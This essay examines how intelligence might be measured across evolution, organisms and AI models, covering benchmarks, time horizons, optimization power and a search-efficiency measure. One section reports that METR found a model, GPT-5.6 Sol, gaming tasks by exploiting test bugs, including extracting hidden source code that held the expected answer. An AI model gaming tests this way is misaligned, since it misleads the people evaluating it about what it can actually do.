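People usually choose evolution's goal after seeing what it produced, which can make almost any result look like a remarkable success. A bridge player receives one of about 635 billion possible hands. Some hand has to come up, but if we call it the target after seeing the cards, the dealer seems to have done something almost impossible.

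Eyes are not quite like this, because most arrangements of cells can't form an image, and sight is useful to many animals. Squid and vertebrates also evolved similar camera-like eyes separately, so we could take the target from one and use the other to check that the first wasn't a fluke. But to work out a success rate, we would also need to count the lineages that could have evolved such eyes but didn't, and it is not obvious whether oak trees, for example, should be included.

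In The Conversation's *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2016), Richard Watson, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, considers tasks that we expect to be difficult for evolution, such as producing the eye, but that turn out to be possible in small steps. He suggests we might then conclude that evolution was "very smart" to have found building blocks that make the problem look easy. The danger in this reasoning is that evolution gets credit for the eye whether the problem was hard or easy. To avoid this, Watson would need evidence about the building blocks that is independent of their success in producing eyes.

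The same problem arises with the citrate-eating bacteria in Lenski's experiment. Eleven populations went 30 years without gaining this ability, but that counts as failure only if using citrate was the task. They had been adapting to life in the flasks in other ways.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by setting the target before evolution starts, which is no longer possible for the eye. For example, the experimenter could define success as resistance to an antibiotic within 1,000 generations, expose 100 populations of bacteria to a weak dose, and count how many succeed. That would give a meaningful success rate under a time limit, although the experimenter would still have chosen the task.

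### Gene networks that generalise

Watson and Szathmáry (2016) give an argument for evolution's intelligence that doesn't depend on the eye. In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, they argue that evolution can learn in the same formal sense as a computer program. A learning system improves in small steps through feedback, and can then use its experience to do well in new situations. In their opinion, if evolution can do this too, it might explain why its designs look so intelligent.

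Genes can switch other genes on or off, and the strength of these connections affects which features develop together. An artificial neural network also consists of units with adjustable connections. According to Watson in the World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016), natural selection changes the connections of a gene network in the direction that increases fitness, much as training changes those of a neural network in the direction that increases reward.

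Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested the idea in a computer simulation. They defined a family of eight imaginary insects with different combinations of features such as wings, antennae and a tail, and used three of them as targets. Selection favoured insects most like the first target for a fixed number of generations, then those most like the second, and so on in rotation. They then ran the evolved gene network from random starting states, without selection, to see which insects it tended to produce.

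The results depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network produced a single compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. With a change every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets, and occasionally three other members of the family that had never been targets.

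As evolution continued, the network's match to the three targets kept improving, but after a while its match to the whole family got worse. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting. A student who memorises the answers to old exam papers can similarly do badly on a new one.

Standard remedies for overfitting in neural networks also worked in the simulation. Small random changes to the targets helped slightly, as did a fitness penalty for strong connections. A penalty for every connection worked best, favouring networks with few of them. The network then produced all eight insects, including the five that selection had never favoured.

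This weakens the objection that natural selection has no foresight. A learning program can't see the future either, but it can make useful predictions if the future resembles the past. In the simulation, the new insects had the same parts as the old ones in different combinations. But the researchers designed them that way and chose the targets. The experiment shows that selection on gene networks can generalise when there is a regular pattern to find, but not how often such patterns occur in nature or whether real insects evolved their wings or eyes this way.

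Watson and Szathmáry also apply the idea to ecosystems. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes the changing relationships between species as a kind of learning without rewards, and calls the connection "much more than a superficial analogy". But selection in this account acts on the members of the ecosystem, not on the ecosystem itself, so it is hard to say what would count as a right answer for the ecosystem. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further and proposes that networks can adapt without any natural selection if their connections give way slightly under stress and something occasionally disturbs them. If this happens in nature, some adaptations we credit to natural selection may have another cause.

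Biologists also disagree about which gene networks should generalise best. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, notes that neural networks with far more adjustable connections than they need to fit their training data often generalise better than smaller ones. He therefore predicts that yeast should generalise better than bacteria because its gene regulation is more complex, and that multicellular organisms should do better still. In the insect simulation, however, networks with fewer connections worked best. Frank offers no new data, but biologists could test his prediction by deciding what counts as success and then moving yeast and bacteria into environments that are new to both.

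### What selection can learn efficiently

The simulation covers one small family of targets. Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) asks more generally which tasks natural selection can learn in a reasonable time. Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, imagines an organism that receives n signals, each of which is on or off, such as the presence of a particular protein. For every combination of signals, x, there is a best response, f(x), which is +1 for "respond" and −1 for "don't respond". The organism's actual response is r(x). Its performance is:

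Perf = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here D(x) is how often each combination occurs. The organism gains a point for the best response and loses a point for any other, so an organism that gives the best response 95% of the time has a performance of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

Valiant calls a class of tasks evolvable if mutation and selection can reach a performance above 1 − ε from any starting point, where ε can be as small as we like. The number of variants, experiences and generations required must not grow exponentially with the number of signals. With 50 signals, a population would need to try only 2,500 variants if the number required grew as the square of the number of signals, but more than a quadrillion if it doubled with each signal. In this model, speed is clearly defined as the number of generations, and the error rate as the share of wrong responses.

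Selection is a restricted kind of learning because only the organism's total performance matters. It is like a student learning from the total mark on each test without ever finding out which answers were wrong.

Some rules can still evolve efficiently under this restriction. Suppose the best rule is to respond only when signals 1 and 4 are both on, and all combinations of signals are equally common. An organism that always responds has a performance of −0.5. A mutation that makes it respond only when signal 1 is on raises its performance to 0.5, and a second mutation that makes it also require signal 4 raises its performance to 1. Each step improves performance, which is what Darwin thought the evolution of the eye required.

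Other rules offer no such steps. Suppose an organism should respond only when an odd number of 20 particular signals are on, out of 50 in total. An organism that uses only 19 of the 20 will be right exactly half the time, as will one that never responds. Both have a performance of zero, so selection cannot favour an organism until its whole rule is right. There are 2⁵⁰ possible rules of this kind. Valiant concedes that such rules may seem biologically unnatural, but says his theory predicts exactly this.

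A learner that can look at individual cases could learn the staircase rule much more easily. Each case gives one equation, and about 60 random cases would almost always be enough to work out the rule by algebra. Natural selection and a person who knows the algebra could face the same problem with the same definition of success, and the person would easily do better. But the person would also have more information, because natural selection works only with the total.

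We can't convert Valiant's results into years, because they describe how fast the difficulty grows, not how long a real population would take. For rules like "signals 1 and 4", his proof uses roughly (n/ε)⁶ experiences to compare variants reliably. With 50 signals and ε = 0.1, that is about 16 quadrillion experiences, though a real population might need far fewer. The proof also assumes that all combinations of signals are equally common, which is unlikely in nature. Valiant leaves open whether biological evolution has powers that his model lacks, though he expects any such powers to fall within what computers can learn. Feldman and Valiant describe evolution as "nothing other than a constrained form of computational learning".

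An eye would take many of these tasks in succession. Valiant suggests that once a simple rule has evolved, its output can become a signal for the next one, so complex structures can build up in layers as long as each layer is useful by itself. A patch of light-sensitive cells can distinguish light from dark, a cup-shaped patch can also detect the light's direction, and a lens can sharpen the image. Each stage has its own best responses, which depend on the environment at the time and on what has already evolved. If someone could write them down for one stage, we could in principle score evolution on it. But the first light-sensitive cells evolved because detecting light was useful, and their task didn't include a lens.

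## Speed and errors in machines

Kurzweil's measure gives its strangest results for computers, because the same program can run at very different speeds. He credited the success of evolutionary algorithms to the speed of computers, and compared them to a lens that concentrates weak sunlight.

Suppose an algorithm needs a million billion operations to find a good design for a bridge. A computer that performs a billion operations per second takes about eleven and a half days, and one that is a million times faster takes a second. If we measure intelligence as achievement divided by time, the algorithm is a million times as intelligent on the second computer, although it performs the same steps and produces the same design.

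Kurzweil also wrote that computers were doubling in speed every year. At that pace, an unchanged program would become about a million times as intelligent in 20 years, because its owner could run it on a much faster machine.

### Scoring the hardware or the method

One response is to score the program and the computer together as one system. We already do this with people, since an IQ test doesn't separate a person's methods from the speed of their nerve cells. The two computers running the bridge algorithm are then different systems, so it isn't strange that they get different scores. But the score now depends partly on money, because the owner can raise it by renting more chips.

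Faster hardware speeds up only the computer's part of the work. If each design needs nine minutes of calculation and one minute of bending a real model, a computer a million times faster makes the whole process only about ten times faster, because the bending still takes a minute. Natural selection is similarly limited by the time organisms need to grow and reproduce.

The other response is to count steps instead of seconds. An algorithm then gets the same score on any computer, which makes sense if the score is meant to measure how good a method is. It also means evolution can't become "smarter than us" by speeding up, as Kurzweil said it could, because speeding up doesn't change the number of steps.

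Speeds are hard to compare because solvers take different kinds of step, such as an arithmetical operation, a mutation or a move in a game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. This comparison ignores the model's computation between actions. By the same measure, a chess player who thinks for an hour about each move is as fast as one who thinks for a second.

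### A dog's mind at high speed

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking. He calculated that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

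A fast mind's abilities also depend on what kind of mind it is. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. Such a dog would never learn algebra, but a time-based score would place it above a person on every problem that both can solve.

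Vinge's example suggests that we can distinguish speed from quality by giving the slower solver more time. If it eventually finds the answer, it was only slow. Evolution does better than the dog on this test, because after four billion years it produced a brain capable of human insight. If the whole process ran a million times faster, it would take four thousand years, as long as Kurzweil allowed for human civilisation, and at a billion times faster it would take four years. This is a thought experiment, because no computer could simulate all the organisms involved.

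### What more computation adds

We can give a language model more time by letting it use more inference compute, which is the computation it does while answering. Generating each piece of text takes some computation, so a model uses more on a question if it first writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT).

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The model itself was unchanged, but its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two questions out of 30.

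Models do much worse when they can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested them this way on 43 sets of questions. Models such as GPT-5.5 had an even chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes. For frontier models, this time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

The amount of computation can also affect which model ranks first. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an index from the company Artificial Analysis that combines many tests. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the index on its maximum setting, but one setting lower it ties with its main rivals at 62. A model's score therefore depends on its setting, much as a person's score depends on how cautious they choose to be.

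### Energy, money and training

Comparing energy use can reverse a ranking by speed. At 20 watts, a human brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. If a model running on one 700-watt computer chip finished the same day's work in an hour, it would be eight times as fast as the person but use 0.7 kilowatt-hours, more than four times as much energy. These figures leave out the energy used by the rest of the person's body and by the chip's cooling.

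Money is a more practical measure for anyone choosing between models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, introduced a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and law. The table uses scores and costs from Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), and the last column divides the cost by the success rate:

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per task attempted | Cost per task completed |
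|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

Opus 5.5 completes the most tasks, but Gemini 4 Carbon costs about a third as much per success. The last column counts only the money wasted on a failure, which would be a poor measure of the harm if a faulty chip design went into production. Its figures would also change if Anthropic halved its prices, even though Opus 5.5 would be no more capable.

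The scores also depend partly on company policy. According to Tamindir, the firm behind the test thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra ranks first when the three fields where the filters operated are excluded.

With any of these measures, we have to decide whether to include training, just as we have to decide whether to include the evolution of the brain in the time an inventor takes. A company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas every person has to go to school separately. If training costs $500 million, it adds ten cents per answer over five billion answers, but $500,000 per answer over the first thousand. Including training would therefore make a widely used model look more efficient than an identical one that hardly anybody used.

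### Human hours as a measure of difficulty

Another option is to time people instead of the machine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, records how long human experts take on a set of tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure as the 50% time horizon. They estimated it at around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

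The hours measure the difficulty of the tasks, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model that took twice as long to do the same tasks would have the same horizon. In this respect METR's test resembles a power test, and it is almost the reverse of Kurzweil's method, which marks a solver down for taking longer.

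The experts are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR asks them to work as fast as they can, and averages only the times of those who succeed. The horizon therefore compares a model's failures with people's times, and doesn't show how often the people failed. A model with a five-hour horizon is not necessarily as reliable as an expert who has five hours.

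METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, both sides equal 1, so p is 50%.

How far one model leads another can depend heavily on the success rate we ask for. *47* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of METR, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the corresponding figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore far ahead at 50% success but only slightly ahead at 80%.

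If we extend both curves to 99% success, the order reverses, with a horizon of about 29 seconds for GPT-5 and 7 seconds for Opus 4.5. These two figures are unreliable. METR says that measuring 99% reliability would take many more short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. The order can reverse because Opus 4.5 has a flatter curve, which means its chance of success changes less with the length of the task.

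The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, which may not reflect how much intelligence they require. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take programmers about two seconds, and GPT-5 tasks that take about three hours. GPT-5's tasks therefore take people about 5,400 times as long, but it is less clear that they are 5,400 times as hard, since a person can spend three hours on 5,400 two-second sums without doing anything hard. METR tries to exclude this kind of length by choosing tasks that people can't easily split into independent parts.

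The essay *How to game the METR plot* argues that assuming such a curve helps to produce the steady doubling, because a new model that solves just one more task is then almost guaranteed to continue the trend. This seems exaggerated, since a run of models that solved no additional long tasks would break the trend, but there is a real problem when there are few very long tasks.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

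### When a correct result breaks the rules

METR also has to decide what counts as a success. It calls it cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

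The horizon changes enormously depending on how METR scores these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR normally uses the first rule, but doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of rule also affects the model's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the last rule multiplies its horizon by more than 20. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing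 models.

There is a good case for counting cheating as failure. A program that only passes the tests is no use to someone who needs it to work. Finding the hidden code may take skill, but not the skill the task is supposed to measure. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a low rate of cheating may partly reflect careful instructions.

METR writes its rules before a test starts, but natural selection has no rules, so somebody would have to decide afterwards which of evolution's solutions were legitimate. For example, cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the habit persists because the chicks survive. This is a success if the task is to raise young, but it looks a lot like cheating if the task is to build a nest.

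METR has since extended its test, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate of doubling every seven months.

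### Whether models and people fail on the same tasks

METR's curve slopes downwards because tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for models. But the relationship is loose. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR normally makes six attempts per task, and GPT-5 succeeded on all six or failed all six in about two thirds of these tasks. If its chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, it would have roughly even odds on each, and only about 3% of tasks would produce either result. Some other feature of the tasks must strongly affect GPT-5's success, although a single human expert might also be better suited to some two-hour tasks than to others.

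GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks, so using extra computation to make more attempts of the same kind would probably not get it much beyond two thirds. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of the tasks. Someone would also still have to recognise which attempts had worked. More tries can help on the tasks with mixed results, but on those GPT-5 always fails, they may help no more than extra speed would help Vinge's dog, though better instructions or a longer attempt might.

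To find out whether people and machines make the same mistakes, researchers have to give them the same items and compare the answers one by one. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed a measure for this in *Beyond Accuracy*, which they called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two solvers agree on an item here if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5.

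Geirhos and colleagues applied this to people and image-recognition networks that had to say what was in a picture. The networks' errors were very similar to one another, but their consistency with people's errors was little better than chance. The networks are much older than today's language models, so the result may not apply to those models. But it shows that two solvers can have similar accuracy and still find quite different items difficult.

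For current models, the evidence comes mainly from comparing kinds of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, succeed at the company's research work. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In a breakdown by kind of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run trained models for users.

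These agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while the best models manage tasks of about a working week on METR's new test. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI and METR use different tasks and ways of judging success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to the choice of tasks. Benchmarks tend to use clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and real work is messier. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides some independent support for Naam. The research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

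METR's November update includes some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers. Training at that scale is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

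Because success varies so much between kinds of work, an overall error rate depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a test has nine monitoring tasks for every task of writing code to run models. At the success rates OpenAI reports, its agents would score 74%. Reversing the proportions would lower their score to 30%. A person who succeeded at half the tasks of each kind would score 50% on both tests, behind the agents on the first but ahead of them on the second.

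## Measuring improvement over chance for the effort spent

Kurzweil set the zero point of intelligence at arbitrary behaviour and marked evolution down for the time it took. Neither step depends on IQ tests, so a measure built from them would need no norm group. We would work out how much better than blind chance a solver does and how much effort it uses.

Several definitions of intelligence consider both the result and the effort spent reaching it. Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability "to optimally use limited resources—including time—to achieve goals". Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes this definition and one by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who called intelligence the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks beforehand like an immense search space. Yudkowsky himself suggested measuring how improbable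 a solver's result is and dividing that by the resources it used.

He had rejected IQ tests as too closely tied to people. He wrote that if the Wright brothers had worked the same way, they would have judged their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.

### How rare a good result is

Yudkowsky calls the first half of his measure optimization power, and defines it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We list the possible outcomes, rank them by how well they meet the solver's goal, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Then:

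Optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

If one combination in a million opens a safe, opening it scores 19.9 bits. A result in the best quarter of outcomes scores two bits, and each further bit means results at least that good are half as common. Kurzweil's division requires a unit of achievement, which nobody has. Measuring in bits needs only a ranking of outcomes, because the score comes from counting how many are at least as good as the result.

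However, a rare result isn't always hard to achieve. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essays, a reader called Toby compared two tasks of writing out ten million ones and zeros. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more sequences qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but most of us would find the song much harder to write.

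Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see a short program that solves it. Someone who could only submit random sequences and be told whether each was right would indeed find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of optimization power as a measure of rarity, but a measure of rarity is still some way from a measure of intelligence. Another reader similarly pointed out that climbing the only hill in a region is easier than finding the highest of many peaks, even if both summits take up the same share of the land.

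### Dividing by the cost

Optimization power also does not account for effort. A thief who tries every combination scores the same 19.9 bits as one who opens the safe in a minute by listening to the lock. Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing the bits by the resources used.

The American economist Robin Hanson objected that this made little sense. He recommended a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on all its inputs. We could then ask how much more the system would achieve with a little more time or memory, instead of dividing one total by another.

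Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he called his division "very naive" and gave an example against it. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion, but he thought the second was probably the better design. He wondered whether we might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one solver ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs can't be ranked.

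A worse fault of dividing bits by trials is that it ranks a typical random guess above almost any serious search. Half of all random guesses land in the better half of the outcomes, so a typical guess achieves about one bit in one trial. A solver that works through 1,000 possibilities to find a one-in-a-million result achieves about 20 bits, or only 0.02 bits per trial.

### Comparing costs with those of a blind search

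The philosopher Robert Chis-Ciure and the biologist Michael Levin avoid this fault by comparing costs directly. In their measure of search efficiency, which they call K, we ask how much a blind search would have to spend to reach the same goal. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define it as:

K = log₁₀(average cost of blind search / average cost of the solver)

A solver that does no better than chance has a K of zero. One that needs a tenth of the effort that chance would has a K of 1, and one that needs a hundredth has a K of 2. Before calculating K, we have to describe the problem in full, including the possible states, the allowed moves, how much effort each move takes and which states count as success.

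K and bits per trial can rank the same two solvers in opposite orders. Suppose A reaches a 20-bit result in 1,000 trials, and B reaches a 25-bit result in 10,000. On average, a blind search needs 2²⁰ trials for the first result and 2²⁵ for the second:

| Solver | Result | Trials | Trials for blind search | Bits per trial | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 1,000 | 1.05 million | 0.02 | 3.0 |
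| B | 25 bits | 10,000 | 33.6 million | 0.0025 | 3.5 |
| One typical guess | 1 bit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |

B used ten times as many trials as A. To match A in bits per trial, B would have needed ten times as many bits, or 200. To match A in K, it needed only a result ten times as rare, which takes 3.3 more bits. K seems more sensible, if only because it ranks the guess last. But neither number shows how A would have done with 10,000 trials. A might have reached 30 bits, or stayed at 20 however long it ran. Hanson's production function would include this information.

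There is also a theoretical reason to use the logarithm of an effort ratio. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) consider problems in which a solver can check whether an answer is right, such as proving a theorem. Given unlimited time, the solver can solve any of these by brute force without learning anything, so learning is useful only because it saves time. They prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speedup equals the information that past experience contains about the solution. For example, making a search 1,000 times faster takes about ten bits of relevant information.

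The blind search in K must use the same moves as the solver, with the same effort per move, so faster hardware speeds up both and leaves K unchanged. Running an evolutionary algorithm on a faster computer therefore doesn't make it more intelligent by this measure, though it does by Kurzweil's. But a person who thinks twice as fast as another, using the same method, doesn't score higher either. Kurzweil probably wouldn't have accepted that, since his argument started from the importance of speed.

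### An amoeba looking for food

Chis-Ciure and Levin apply K to two living things without brains. The first is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that can follow a chemical signal to its source. They imagine a cell that has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, to reach food.

They model the blind search on how these cells wander without a signal to follow. Wandering a distance L takes roughly L²/D, where D describes how quickly the cells spread out. In experiments, D is between 30 and 40 square micrometres per minute, so the blind search takes 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They take the time with a signal to be about 100 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as a blind search, and its K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

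They point out that some versions of the formula use 2D instead of D, which would lower K to between 1.88 and 2.00. The figure of 100 seconds is more doubtful, because a cell would have to move at 60 micrometres a minute to make the journey in that time. *A Cytohesin Homolog in Dictyostelium Amoebae* reports a speed of about 10 micrometres a minute for normal cells following this kind of signal. The 313 cells in *Harnessing Motile Amoeboid Cells as Trucks for Microtransport and ‐Assembly* averaged about 5.5 micrometres a minute, although they were moving spontaneously. At 10 micrometres a minute, the journey takes 600 seconds and K falls to between 1.4 and 1.5.

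The choice of blind search matters even more. L²/D is roughly the time a randomly wandering cell needs to get 100 micrometres from its starting point in any direction, and most cells that get that far will have missed the food. Suppose the food is a patch 20 micrometres across in the middle of a dish two millimetres across. With D at 35, a cell that starts 100 micrometres from the centre and wanders at random takes about 23 days on average to find it. K is then 3.5 for a journey of 600 seconds and 4.3 for one of 100 seconds. A larger dish would raise K further, even though the amoeba would behave the same way.

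### A flatworm growing a new head

The second case is a flatworm that can regrow its head. Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2019), whose experiment Chis-Ciure and Levin describe, kept worms in a solution of barium chloride, which interferes with the electrical signals between cells. Within 72 hours, about 83% of the worms had lost their heads. By day 37 they had grown new ones that tolerated barium. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known coding sequences, or roughly 2%, were more active or less active in the new heads than in normal ones.

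Hartl, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Remapping and navigation of an embedding space via error minimization*, find this remarkable because flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild. They argue that the worm has no time for trial and error, and must have some general way of finding which genes to change.

To calculate K, Chis-Ciure and Levin imagine a worm that searches blindly:

1. They assume that tolerance requires changing ten particular genes out of the 2,700 at the same time.
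2. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes from 2,700.
3. The worm has about 100,000 stem cells, and each tries one new combination every 30 hours, when it divides.
4. Trying every combination would take 5.6 × 10²² rounds, or about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. That is more than ten billion times the age of the universe.
5. The real worm took 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds.

Dividing 6 × 10²⁷ by 3.2 million gives about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21. The paper calls this a minimum, and the estimate is cautious in one respect, because the blind worm searches only the 2,700 genes that turned out to matter. Searching all 138,026 sequences would have raised K to about 38.

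But the experiment didn't show that ten genes have to change together. This number is an assumption, and K depends heavily on it:

| Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 20 | 44 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would have done barely better than chance. The calculation also assumes that only one combination works. If one in a million combinations worked, K would fall from 21 to 15.

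A third assumption is that a combination is useless until all ten genes are right. Suppose instead that each useful change helps a cell survive slightly better by itself. Then 100,000 cells could test each of the 2,700 genes separately in a single round. Even if the worm had to repeat this for each of the ten genes, it would need only ten rounds, or twelve and a half days. This crude method would be faster than the real worm, which took 37 days. So a K of 21 may mean that the worm searches very well, or only that the problem is much easier than the comparison with blind search suggests.

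Evolution may also have done some of the searching already. Flatworms may never meet barium in the wild, but their ancestors probably survived other disturbances to their cells' electrical signals. If the worm reuses an old response to those disturbances, its K includes credit for a search that took place long before the experiment.

### Choosing the space and the blind search

In both cases, the result depends heavily on how someone chooses to describe the problem. An archer's hit on a bullseye 10 centimetres across measures 6.6 bits if the possible outcomes are only the points on the one-metre target, but 13.6 bits if they are all the points on a wall ten metres square. For the eye, we would have to decide that sight was the goal, and also whether the possible outcomes include every arrangement of atoms, every arrangement of cells or every sequence of DNA.

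Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge this. Their example is a brain circuit with 10,000 nerve cells, where a random search could vary the strength of the connections, the cells' firing rates or whole sequences of electrical pulses. Each choice changes the number of possibilities by orders of magnitude. In their view, the advantage of K is that researchers have to state these choices. This is an improvement on Kurzweil's page, which has no figures to check, but two researchers who state different choices will still get different scores.

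A blind search can be more or less efficient, depending on whether it keeps track of failed tries. Someone who guesses combinations at random and forgets each one needs a million tries on average to open the safe, while someone who keeps a list needs half a million. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025), which compares ways of fitting pieces together into a cube, starts from a random search that already avoids going back to dead ends. It then calculates, for each method, the average number of new positions that each position leads to. A search six moves deep that generates 1,093 positions has an average of three, and one that generates 127 has an average of two.

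We could also use a baseline other than chance. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses puzzle games to compare a machine with people who are also seeing each game for the first time. The machine reaches the target if it needs no more actions than they do. This baseline avoids arguments about random searches, but it makes humans the reference group again.

### Paying for the result

K can account for the energy, time or anything else that each move uses. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe it as a measure of work saved, but they count only time in both of their cases. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions, on the grounds that a solver that acts less often also explores less and takes fewer risks. The paper calls this choice an "opinionated decision".

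We have to count the same resources on both sides of the comparison. Chis-Ciure and Levin write that K for the flatworm would be much higher if they hadn't allowed the blind search 100,000 cells working in parallel. But the real worm also has 100,000 cells. If we count every cell's time on both sides, the number of cells cancels out and K is still 21.

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson noted that wealth and power also help people to achieve unlikely goals, and asked what distinguished them from intelligence. Another reader answered that wealth is a way to outsource intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is paying for the work of clever engineers. Even if this is true, it doesn't make the buyer clever. If we count only attempts, a thief who pays the safe's manufacturer $50,000 for the combination has a K of 6, because he opens the safe at the first attempt.

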